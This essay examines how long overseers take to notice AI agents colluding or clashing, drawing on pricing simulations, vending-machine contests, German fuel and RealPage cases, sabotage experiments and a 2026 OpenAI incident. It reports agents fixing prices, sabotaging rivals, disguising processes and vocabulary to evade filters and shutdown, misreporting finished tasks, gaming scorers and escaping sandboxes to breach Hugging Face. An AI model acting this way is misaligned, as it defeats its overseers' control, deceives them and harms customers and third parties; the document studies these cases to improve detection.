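Suppose two sellers pay $10 an item, charge $14 and share 100 customers equally. Each earns $200. If one of them charges $13.99 instead, it gets all 100 customers and earns $399. Its rival has the same incentive, so if they compete, the price should fall until it is barely above $10. With eight sellers, each has more to gain from undercutting, because an equal share of the customers at $14 earns only $50.

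All of Anthropic's agents paid the same wholesale price, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which customers. By round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see everyone's prices on a public board, and they matched one another to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence than an agreed floor, because competing sellers of an identical product should also end up at the same price, just above cost. Collusion would push the price higher, but Anthropic does not report the price level. It also does not say how many times it ran the game or which models played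 it, so the result shows that collusion can form within three rounds, but not how often it does.

Other results suggest that such agreements may be fragile. In the simulations by Keppo and colleagues, prices were nearly competitive when there were five sellers. Anthropic describes agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does. The agents could talk to one another, settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which ruined their joint reward. Anthropic attributes this to copies of a model behaving alike in similar situations. This similarity could help them reach a high price, but it could also make them abandon it together.

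### Why older pricing programs took so long

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that two Q-learning programs could learn to keep prices high and punish price cuts without being told to. Their experiments shaped much of the later debate about algorithmic collusion, but the programs learned extremely slowly. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses the same market and basic program, so it can show why learning took so long.

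The program chooses among 15 prices and remembers its own last price and its rival's, which gives 225 possible situations. It keeps a separate estimate for each price in each situation, 3,375 in all. After each decision it corrects only one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · (profit + γ · best estimate in the new situation)

Here α is the learning rate, 0.1 in these experiments, and γ is the weight on future profits, 0.95. If the old estimate is 5.00, the latest profit 0.30 and the best estimate in the new situation 5.20, the corrected estimate is 0.9 × 5.00 + 0.1 × (0.30 + 4.94), or about 5.02. The program has to repeat these small corrections across thousands of estimates, and the correct values keep changing because its rival is learning too.

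The program also has to experiment. It picks prices at random at first, then does so less and less often. After 100,000 decisions it still picks a random price 37 per cent of the time, and this falls to 1 per cent only after about 460,000. Conjeaud and colleagues let each program make a million decisions. The table converts the two speeds into calendar time.

| How often a seller sets its price | Three rounds | One million decisions |
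|---|---|---|
| Every second | 3 seconds | 12 days |
| Every minute | 3 minutes | 1.9 years |
| Every hour | 3 hours | 114 years |
| Every day | 3 days | 2,700 years |

The comparison is rough because three rounds is the time taken to reach an agreement, while a million decisions is the length of a whole run, and prices may have risen much earlier in that run. A firm could also train its program in a simulated market before using it in a real one. Still, a program that started learning in a real shop, where prices changed once a day, would have learned too slowly to pose much risk. Language models already have general knowledge of price wars and cartels, which is probably why agents built on them need so few rounds.

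Collusion that forms quickly is a problem for screens that need prices from before it began. A Q-learning program produces these prices during its long learning period, but agents that agree on a price floor in the third round leave at most two rounds of competitive prices.

### When sellers change prices at different times

Most simulations, including those of 2020, assume that all sellers set their prices at the same moment. Conjeaud and colleagues instead model two sellers that each change their price at random times. Whenever one does, the other changes its price at the same moment with probability q.

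The first tests used programs that have no memory of past prices and therefore cannot punish a rival. When these programs changed prices simultaneously, they often reached high prices anyway. When q was near zero, the outcome was hardly distinguishable from competition.

A version with only two prices shows why timing matters. When both programs charge the low price, profits are poor and both gradually lower their estimate of what that price is worth. If they can change prices at the same moment, both may switch to the high price together, earn more and stay there for a while. If only one can change its price, it switches alone, loses its customers to the other and goes back. To check this, Conjeaud and colleagues let two programs learn with simultaneous price changes for 100,000 steps, then made them change prices at different times. After that, the programs stopped returning to the high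 price.

Programs that remember prices were harder to disrupt, especially if they knew their rival's current price. Those programs colluded strongly even at q = 0. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, they still consistently punished the cut and then returned to high prices. Programs that knew only the average price their rival had charged since their own last change again needed a high q to collude.

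Conjeaud and colleagues conclude that platforms should publish prices averaged over time instead of current prices. They also criticise FuelWatch, a scheme in Western Australia, for combining the two conditions that favoured collusion in their simulations. Since 2001, FuelWatch has required petrol stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time.

The study measured how much the programs colluded at the end of a run, not how long collusion took to form. We also learn little from it about agents that can write to each other. Two such agents selling the same product can agree on a minimum price of $14 and then raise their prices an hour apart.

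### Cartels among simulated vending machines

Andon Labs runs a longer test called Vending-Bench Arena, in which each agent manages a vending machine at the same location. The agents buy stock, set prices, and can write to suppliers and to each other. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in the test to fix prices. According to Claude World, the model recruited all three of its competitors and set prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

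The agreements often broke down. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a later contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All three paid $1.50 for a bottle. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, the GPT model two and Kimi one.

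A betrayal of this kind does not necessarily help customers much. At $2.14 they save one cent a bottle and still pay 64 cents more than the machine's operator paid. They save more only if the other agents respond with their own cuts and the price keeps falling. Such a price war is also a warning to overseers. The 14 broken truces on record mean that agents made at least 14, and agents that broke one agreement may well make another.

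Models differ in how readily they collude, with no steady trend from older to newer ones. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs' post of May 2026, found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels but did so less than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, published in June, tested a newer Anthropic model. Andon Labs ran the Arena five times with Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 as competitors, and whenever the agents colluded on prices, Fable 5 had started it. Across 12 runs of other simulated businesses, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

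Training may explain part of the change between versions. *New Claude Opus 4.8*, a second-hand source consisting of notes on a video about the release, says that training in business skills had inadvertently made the previous model, Opus 4.7, more dishonest, and that Anthropic changed that training. Opus 4.8 then earned less in the vending simulation, negotiated worse with other agents and fell for more scams. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports markedly better honesty when the model works as an agent, but a more honest model does not necessarily collude less, and nobody has published a comparison in which only this training differed. If the notes are right, a developer that trains its agents to earn more can unintentionally make them more prone to collude.

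How well these results carry over to real shops depends partly on the agents' reasons. In one run, Opus 4.8 declined to raise prices with a rival because this was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks the model refused mostly out of fear of consequences, whereas an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, gave ethical reasons. Opus 4.8 also excused some misconduct by saying that no real people were involved. In a real market it might therefore behave better than in the simulation, or worse if it concluded that nobody was watching. Opus 5 noted that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors.

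### Petrol stations in Germany

Outside simulations, the most thorough evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around mid-2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) examines prices at every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018.

Nobody had published a list of the stations that used the software, so the researchers had to infer which ones did. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price in a day, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival's price change. If at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 30 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the shifts fell in mid-2017, when vendors were advertising the software.

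Stations that adopt new software may also differ in other ways, such as having better managers. To separate the software's effect from these differences, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for headquarters' support, which makes adoption more likely but should not depend on any one station's manager. This method works only if headquarters did not change its pricing in other ways at the same time.

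By this method, adoption raised a station's margin by about 9 per cent. The pattern across markets is more revealing than the average:

| Local market | Change in margins after adoption |
|---|---|
| One station, no competitor in its postcode | None that the data could establish |
| Two stations, one adopts | None |
| Two stations, both adopt | About 38 per cent, or 3.2 cents a litre |

If the software only predicted demand better, a station without competitors should have gained as well. Where both stations used the software, each also became more likely to respond to a price cut by immediately cutting its own price, which makes undercutting pointless. Neither became more likely to follow a price increase.

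Margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs. Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs needed time to learn. The one-year estimate comes from the 2021 version of the study, and later accounts do not repeat it. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarise a revised analysis in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that uses four signs of adoption instead of three. It identifies about 20 per cent of stations as adopters and estimates an average rise in margins of 15 per cent. In markets with two or three stations that had all adopted, the rise was almost 40 per cent. The central finding therefore held under the new method, and it remains in the journal version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

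The study established that competition weakened, but it remains uncertain whether this was collusion. The researchers found no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any brand or software vendor, and economic theory offers other reasons why prices might rise when algorithms compete. For example, programs might make similar mistakes in estimating demand.

Even this much took years to recognise. If margins rose from mid-2018, the first working paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020), appeared about two years later, and the journal article almost six years later. In two-station markets where both stations adopted pricing algorithms, average prices rose by 4 cents a litre. If two such stations in a small town together sold 6 million litres a year, drivers there would have paid €240,000 more each year, and €480,000 more by the time of the working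 paper.

The delay occurred even though officials already had the price data. Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a unit of the Federal Cartel Office, the national competition authority, so officials had the first signs of higher margins on the day they appeared. But the records did not show who used pricing software, and fuel prices move constantly with the price of oil. The pattern became visible only after somebody worked out, station by station, who had adopted the software. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities carry out a census of pricing software, which would have made that work unnecessary.

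The reporting rule may have affected how the programs behaved. It makes every rival's current price visible, and in simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues, collusion survived unsynchronised price changes when programs could see those prices. They also cite research that found the German rule increased competition, presumably because drivers could compare prices too. Both effects may be real, and the balance between them may have changed as more stations adopted the software.

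### RealPage and American rents

Landlords in the United States had used software from the Texas company RealPage for more than a decade before most tenants heard of it. The case concerns competitors pooling information through shared software, not agents that learned to collude by themselves, but it still shows how long each stage of a response can take.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's products used confidential data from competing landlords to recommend rents to each of them. The data included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy estimates. The software also contained rules, which RealPage called guardrails, that tended to push rents above competitive levels. Landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings for users of the software. The government objected to these practices and alleged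 that RealPage and its customers knew the software would align the landlords' rents.

| Date | Event | Time since the press report |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The news organisation ProPublica publishes an investigation, and tenants begin to sue | – |
| August 2024 | The Department of Justice and several states sue RealPage | 22 months |
| January 2025 | They add six property management companies to the suit | 27 months |
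| November 2025 | The department and RealPage propose a settlement | 37 months |
| May 2026 | A judge approves it | 43 months |

Clark and Ershov count more than 20 private lawsuits against RealPage in 2022 and 2023. The government's suit came almost two years after the press report. RealPage had to follow the settlement's terms as soon as the settlement was proposed, so the last six months in the table did not delay the remedy. The public had 60 days to comment (Department of Justice, 2025), and Dixon (2026) reported the judge's approval in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*.

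The terms bar RealPage, with narrow exceptions, from using competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent. It may still train its models on such data if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from a current lease. RealPage must also leave landlords free to reject its recommendations, and a monitor will check its compliance for three years. ProPublica notes that the company agreed to stop surveying landlords for confidential information. The age requirement resembles the remedy that Conjeaud and colleagues propose, since both prevent competitors from seeing each other's current behaviour.

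RealPage's customers settled separately. A judge approved an agreement with the landlord Greystar in March 2026, according to Fowler's *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (2026). In June a judge approved the landlord LivCor's $7 million settlement with nine states, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). A Department of Justice (2026) filing shows that the proceedings were still under way in July, almost four years after the press report.

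The main parties settled, so no trial established how much the software raised rents or when any overcharge began. It is therefore unknown how long any overcharge went undetected. Only the response is well documented. It took just over three years, even though investigators had contracts, marketing material, meeting minutes and people to question. Rico (2025) writes that critics called the arrangement "algorithmic collusion", but much of the evidence was traditional. Two agents that had learned to match each other's prices would have left far less such evidence.

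### How long human cartels last

In 1991, Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard estimated that a cartel had at most a 13 to 17 per cent chance of being discovered in a given year, based on American cartels that were eventually prosecuted, in cases from 1961 to 1988. A 2006 review by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow found that cartels lasted about five years on average, although many collapsed within a year or two and some survived for decades.

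If the chance of discovery is h each year, the share of cartels still undiscovered after t years is

(1 − h)^t

If a cartel has a 15 per cent chance of being discovered each year (h = 0.15), 44 per cent of cartels remain undiscovered after five years and 20 per cent after ten. Half are found within about 4.3 years. If the hypothetical cartel overcharged customers by $100,000 a day, they would have lost about $156 million by then.

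These estimates are probably optimistic, because they leave out the cartels that nobody found. Many human cartels are discovered because a member confesses or an employee talks, which is unlikely when agents have settled on high prices by themselves. But machine cartels might be easier to find where the agents write everything down and somebody keeps the logs. No one has enough cases yet to estimate h for machine cartels.

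The tuned price monitor described earlier needed about a year of daily data to detect a small rise. That is slow, but it looks useful compared with 4.3 years. However, somebody has to be running the monitor on the right market from the start, and Germany had the data but no such monitor. A regret test would also have needed the sellers' own records.

### What authorities can see and demand

A competition authority can collect public prices without anyone's permission, and in some markets, such as German fuel, firms have to supply them. It cannot normally see messages between two firms' agents, internal instructions, or each firm's sales at each price. In Anthropic's game, an authority with this access would see the matched prices on the listings board but not the private channel in which the agents agreed on a price floor.

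Authorities can demand more once they open an inquiry. The US Department of Justice can require documents and answers from firms before it sues anyone. The European Commission can investigate a whole sector without first suspecting a particular firm if rigid prices or other circumstances suggest that competition is not working. These powers could cover agents' prompts, logs and messages. But a firm can hand over only what it has kept, and an employee may not know about an agreement their agent made. Requiring firms to keep these records would therefore make the existing powers more useful.

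The kind of collusion determines what an authority may do with the evidence. According to Clark and Ershov, existing competition law already covers firms that explicitly agree to collude through algorithms. In most countries, firms that adopt pricing software independently don't break competition law, even if the programs then learn to keep prices high. One half of Anthropic's experiment could therefore be illegal and the other legal. An agreed price floor looks like an ordinary cartel, although courts would still have to decide whether messages between two agents amount to an agreement between their firms.

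Clark and Ershov describe several proposals to close this gap. Authorities could prohibit particular pricing rules, such as punishing every price cut. Such rules are easier to find in a program than in a person's head because they are written in its code. This argument is stronger for a short pricing program than for a language model, whose code contains no readable rule about prices. Authorities could also test an agent in simulated markets. In 2018, the year margins at the petrol stations began to rise, Germany's Monopolies Commission, an advisory body, suggested shifting the burden of proof, so that a firm involved in an infringement would have to show that its algorithm had not contributed. It also proposed reviewing whether suppliers of pricing software should be liable. The commission wanted more evidence before recommending either change.

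American states have acted faster to regulate shared pricing software. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 prohibits landlords from setting rents with algorithms that coordinate prices among them. Since January 2026, California has prohibited using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, as well as coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. The California law covers every industry and makes it easier for plaintiffs to get a case past its first stage.

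Both laws respond to cases like RealPage. They would help much less against two separately owned agents that watch each other's public prices, because the agents may share no product, make no agreement and use no coercion. A penalty on high prices would apply to such agents, but no authority in these cases could impose one.

For each case, the table lists the moments that determine whether detection is in time. In the simulations, recognition means that researchers identified the collusion, and no real customers were at risk.

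| Case | Onset | First sign | Recognition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pricing game, private channel | Rounds 1 to 3 | An offer to coordinate in round 1 | Unknown; published August 2026 | None reported |
| Anthropic's pricing game, no messages | Unknown | Prices equal to the penny | Unknown; published August 2026 | None reported |
| Vending-Bench Arena, Opus 4.6 | Unknown | Unknown; probably messages to rivals | By February 2026 | Unknown |
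| German petrol stations | About mid-2018, if it was collusion | Official price data, from about mid-2018 | Working paper in 2020 | Unknown |
| RealPage (shared software) | Unknown | Unknown | Press report in October 2022; federal suit in August 2024 | Settlement terms from November 2025 |

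## How rivalries between agents start, escalate and come to light

Unlike a price cartel, which can go unnoticed for years, a conflict between agents usually breaks something. A website goes down, a file disappears or a job never runs, and somebody complains. If every conflict leads to a complaint, overseers need no special monitor for rivalries.

The complaint often comes after the damage, too late to prevent much of it. The damage is also poor evidence of what caused it. A website may keep going down because of a faulty program, an outside attacker or two agents with incompatible instructions, and whoever repairs it will probably suspect one of the first two.

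### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's example of agents told to rewrite one program in different languages comes from an experiment it published in August 2026. In each run, three copies of one Claude model worked on a Python program on a shared machine, at first unaware of one another. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs with each model. They based the experiment on behaviour they had seen in real use.

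With every model, the agents soon reasoned that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to protect their own work and sabotage the others'. Some wrote programs that repeatedly shut down a rival's programs. Others spread self-copying malicious code or locked their rivals out of the machine. The researchers sorted the runs by how they ended.

| Ending | What happened | What the three users would probably find |
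|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out | One translation, and two agents without access |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up | One translation and two unfinished jobs |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to stop | Notes about the conflict, perhaps with a request for a decision |
| None | The agents were still in conflict after four hours | A program that keeps changing language |

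Ninety-eight per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, with dozens still unresolved when time ran out. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

Agents can do considerable sabotage before they reach a truce. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed its actions and made peace. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. Newer models may therefore leave an overseer less time to intervene before the first damage, even if they settle the conflict better.

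Some truces also left users with less than they had asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but on which Rust would probably win, and the losers then abandoned their own users' instructions. An overseer who checked only whether the program worked would have seen a success. Two of the three users would have learned later that the agents had settled the matter among themselves.

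The experiment measured when the agents stopped fighting. It did not measure when a person could have noticed the conflict, but it gives an idea of how much time an overseer would have had to step in. During a two-hour conflict, an overseer who checked every ten minutes would have had several chances, while one who came back at the end of the working day would have found only the result.

Conditions were harsher than in most workplaces, because nobody could reconcile the three goals and the agents had enough control of the machine to lock one another out. But Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, from June 2026, describes a rivalry that nobody had planned. Agents working on mathematics problems sometimes started by accident in the same folder, with shared files and a shared limit on requests. Many of them shut down the agents they shared with, and tried to avoid being shut down themselves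 by giving their own processes (running programs) misleading names or by starting decoys. This single case shows that an ordinary set-up error can start a rivalry, but not how often that happens.

### Finding out who did it

Agents disguised themselves in both cases. In the staged conflict, some made malicious code look like another agent's work, and others made it look like routine maintenance.

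Suppose agent A shuts down agent B's program with a script that carries agent C's name. An overseer who trusts the name will suspend C. A then continues its sabotage with one fewer rival. Blaming the wrong agent can therefore do more harm than taking longer to identify the right one.

A record of which account started each process would help if the overseer kept it on a separate machine where the agents could not edit it, but it would still mislead if one agent had taken over another's account. The agents' written reasoning was more informative in this experiment. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its program identify itself as a rival's, and called this "camouflage". Anyone reading that plan would have known who was responsible, although newer models may write less of this down.

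Agents can also be wrong about who is attacking them. The underlying problem for the Mythos 5 agents was that several had started in the same folder, but some concluded that a safety filter was shutting them down because of keywords in their reasoning. They decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". An overseer who saw this would reasonably suspect an attempt to escape monitoring and might spend days on that theory.

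### Competition without hostility

Agents can do a lot of damage without attacking anyone. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Users would have struggled to tell this from a deliberate attempt to overload the system. One such program sends 1,800 requests a minute, and ten of them would reach 2.4 million in a little over two hours, so an alarm on request rates could go off within the first minute. The alarm could not distinguish competing agents from an outside attack or from a faulty program that repeats every failed request. But the overseer can limit requests per account before knowing the cause, and this is a sensible first response in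 all three cases.

Other rivalries do not show up as lower overall scores. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated groups of 4 to 16 researchers who each had an agent and shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Any agent could cancel or cut back anyone's jobs. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models did this to other researchers' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, compared with 0.59 times for Claude Sonnet 5 and never for Claude Opus 5. Sonnet 5 also judged whether there had been consent. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

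An overseer who watched only the total output would see nothing wrong, and might even prefer the agents that interfered. The researcher whose job disappeared would notice the loss but could easily misread it, because a missing result could also mean that the researcher's own agent had been idle. Most agents in the larger teams never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82 to 25 per cent.

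### Three older cases

Simpler programs got in each other's way long before language models did, and people took anything from minutes to years to notice.

Wikipedia's bots repair links, correct spelling and remove vandalism. In 2017, Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues published an analysis of edits from 2001 to 2010. On the English Wikipedia, other bots reversed each bot's edits an average of 105 times over those ten years, while human editors reversed each other's edits about three times on average. Two bots, Xqbot and Darknessbot, undid thousands of each other's edits across more than 3,600 articles in 2009 and 2010. Every page's history was public throughout, but the study appeared more than six years after the period it covers. Few people had a reason to count the reversals because each one did so little harm.

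The study may have overstated the conflict. R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker re-examined the question later in 2017 and concluded that the great majority of these reversals were routine maintenance. If human editors move a page and then move it back, for example, bots update the links each time, and the second update undoes the first.

In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen described how two sellers' repricing programs had driven up the price of a textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, on Amazon. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other set its own at 1.270589 times the first one's. Each day, the prices were therefore multiplied by

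0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

which is a rise of about 27 per cent. When a member of Eisen's laboratory tried to buy a copy, the dearer one cost $2.2 million. Ten days later it cost more than $23 million. Then one seller cut its price to $106.23, and the other's followed to about $135.

If the more expensive copy started at $135 and its price rose at a constant rate, the price had been climbing for about 41 days before the laboratory noticed. An alarm for any textbook priced above $1,000 would have gone off on the ninth day. Neither program was hostile, and each pricing rule would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price.

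In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. According to the regulators' report, an automated program began selling a very large number of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the share market, at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster.

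Traders noticed the crash at once, but regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to it by placing orders he did not intend to fill, though how much he contributed is still disputed. During the crash, an automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds, after which their price stabilised and began to recover. The safeguard reacted to the threat of an extreme price movement, so it worked before anyone understood what was happening.

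### Early signs

These cases suggest four signs that an overseer could look for before the damage becomes serious. Each of them also has innocent causes.

| Sign | Evidence that it accompanies conflict | Innocent behaviour that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated reversals of the same work | Some of the Wikipedia bots | Bots that update a link whenever people move a page |
| Revoked access | Lockouts in Anthropic's conflict experiment | An administrator who removes old accounts |
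| Rising request rates | The job-queue experiment | A busy day, or a program that repeats failed requests |
| Competing processes that stop and restart in a loop | Agents in the conflict experiment that repeatedly shut down rivals' programs | Standard software that restarts any program after a crash |

Reversals and restarts can begin as soon as two agents work on the same thing, but revoked access is a late sign, because in many runs a lockout ended the conflict. An agent can also go silent without having lost its access. In a simulated clinic, Paliskara and colleagues used software that retired any agent after five empty replies in a row. With GPT-5.6 Terra, this happened in 118 of 120 runs in which the agents could not message each other.

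To tell conflict from maintenance, an overseer could check whether anything other than the two agents' own edits changed between one reversal and the next. If people had moved the page, the bots were probably doing their job, but if nothing else had changed, conflict is more likely. No one in these studies measured how often such a check would be wrong, and if real conflicts are rare, even a good check will produce mostly false alerts. It therefore matters that the first response does little harm when an alert is false. Pausing changes to one shared program for ten minutes disrupts little, while suspending an agent on suspicion alone may lose its user a day's work.

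The earliest warning of a conflict may come before the agents do anything. In the conflict experiment, the three instructions were incompatible from the start, so a list of the agents allowed to change the program, with the purpose of each, would have revealed the problem before any code was written. Whether anyone can keep such a list depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations have agreed on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation could keep the list itself, and several could make it part of their agreement. In an open environment such as the internet, nobody could compel agents' owners to contribute, and each organisation would see only the signs of conflict on its own machines.

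### Agents that ask for a human

An agent in a conflict has information an outside observer may lack, including its own instructions and a record of what it did to the other agents. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents explained in writing that their instructions conflicted, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. Some apologised, and one Opus 4.8 agent wrote that it had "behaved badly". These written explanations can save an overseer much of the work of finding out who did what.

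But the agents wrote these notes after the sabotage they apologised for, and left them in text files and in the comments that accompany code changes. A person might not look there for days unless a program forwards requests for help to whoever is on duty. Removing the malicious code may also destroy evidence that an investigator needs, which is another reason to keep records where agents cannot edit them.

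Agents may also fail to report problems. Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents in teams were less likely than single agents to check the whole system for safety failures, and more likely to ignore problems, explain them away or treat them as someone else's responsibility. The gap between team and single-agent behaviour was not consistently smaller in more capable models. Anderson notes that no agent is known to have reported the Hugging Face attack either, so an overseer can't conclude that nothing is wrong just because no agent has reported a problem.

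The reports that agents do make may be wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tested agents that had email accounts, a chat service and their own virtual machines. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system contradicted this. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, could not reliably recognise when to defer to their owners, yet they readily asked for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. Most requests for help from agents like these would concern ordinary uncertainty, so a request alone is weak evidence of conflict. A request that names another agent and the file or budget in dispute is stronger evidence.

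Giving one agent responsibility for the whole system seems to help. In experiments by Jones, a designated safety lead brought behaviour back to that of single agents, while mutual criticism and group chat did not reliably do so. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead to Claude teams that shared a computing budget, and teams of every size did better. In another of their tasks, four agents competed to get code into a release before a deadline. Without a lead, the Claude teams achieved about 80 per cent of the best possible result. With a lead, a published order of priority and a decision about which change to leave out, they reached 97 per cent, though in only a few runs. Such a lead settles many conflicts before they start, and would be a natural choice to alert a person.

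Asking for help can still put an agent at a disadvantage. If it pauses to wait for an answer, its rivals keep working, and in the runs that ended in passivity, the last active agent was left in possession of the disputed program. A request for a human could instead freeze the program for every agent until someone decides. But an agent could then request a freeze whenever a rival was about to finish, so the overseer would have to answer quickly and record which agents ask and how often they had good reason.

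## Whether early warnings were acted on: the OpenAI agent incidents of 2026

A warning prevents harm only if someone understands it and acts. The best evidence on whether overseers do so comes from the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing built message boards that nobody had intended. Agents on one of these boards later broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has published a timeline showing roughly when its staff received each warning and what they did next.

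### From the first note to the break-in

The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many had no internet access, but they could install software from a package store that OpenAI ran internally. According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote a file to this store on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left the first note there, asking others for a file it needed for its task. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login to the store, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

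By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the store, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the store. The next day, a security tool flagged unusual probing of the research network. Responders traced the probing to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

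The agents' activity overloaded the store, which failed late on 4 July. On 5 July, another alert led responders to discover the administrator-level intrusion. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store. This cleared the message board as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know that the board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant.

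OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had regained internet access and set up a new board. Two days later, one of them shared working Hugging Face credentials that it had found online. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They went from a single component to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

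Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to start shutting the evaluation down, and on 20 July it linked its agents to the break-in.

| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First note to the June alert | 12 May to 27 June | 46 days |
| Internal sighting to the break-in | About 26 May to 11 July | About 46 days |
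| June alert to the break-in | 27 June to 11 July | 14 days |
| Security incident to the break-in | 5 to 11 July | 6 days |
| Break-in to the alert that exposed it | 11 to 19 July | 8 days |
| First note to the connection with Hugging Face | 12 May to 20 July | 69 days |

OpenAI's detection delay was 69 days counted from the first unauthorised note, or 9 days counted from the attack. Either way, OpenAI recognised the problem too late to protect Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues note that Hugging Face reports cutting off access to its infrastructure on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's alert.

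The response on 19 July was also slow. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five hours after the alert at 12:03. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of a machine in OpenAI's own research environment. Pausing the runs within 30 minutes, the limit OpenAI now sets for severe alerts, might have prevented both.

### What outside investigators could reconstruct

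OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues, from METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main July board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. More than 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours of the first message. An overseer who noticed the board that evening would have had about two and a half days before the agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers.

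Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. They generally recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes agents that declined to take part and a few that acted to stop transfers of private data, which somewhat qualifies Anderson's observation that no agent tried to stop the attack. None of these agents is known to have alerted a person.

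Most of the agents aimed to fool the program that would score their work, because many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. OpenAI could have listed these 198 tasks before the evaluation began and used the list to identify which agents to watch most closely.

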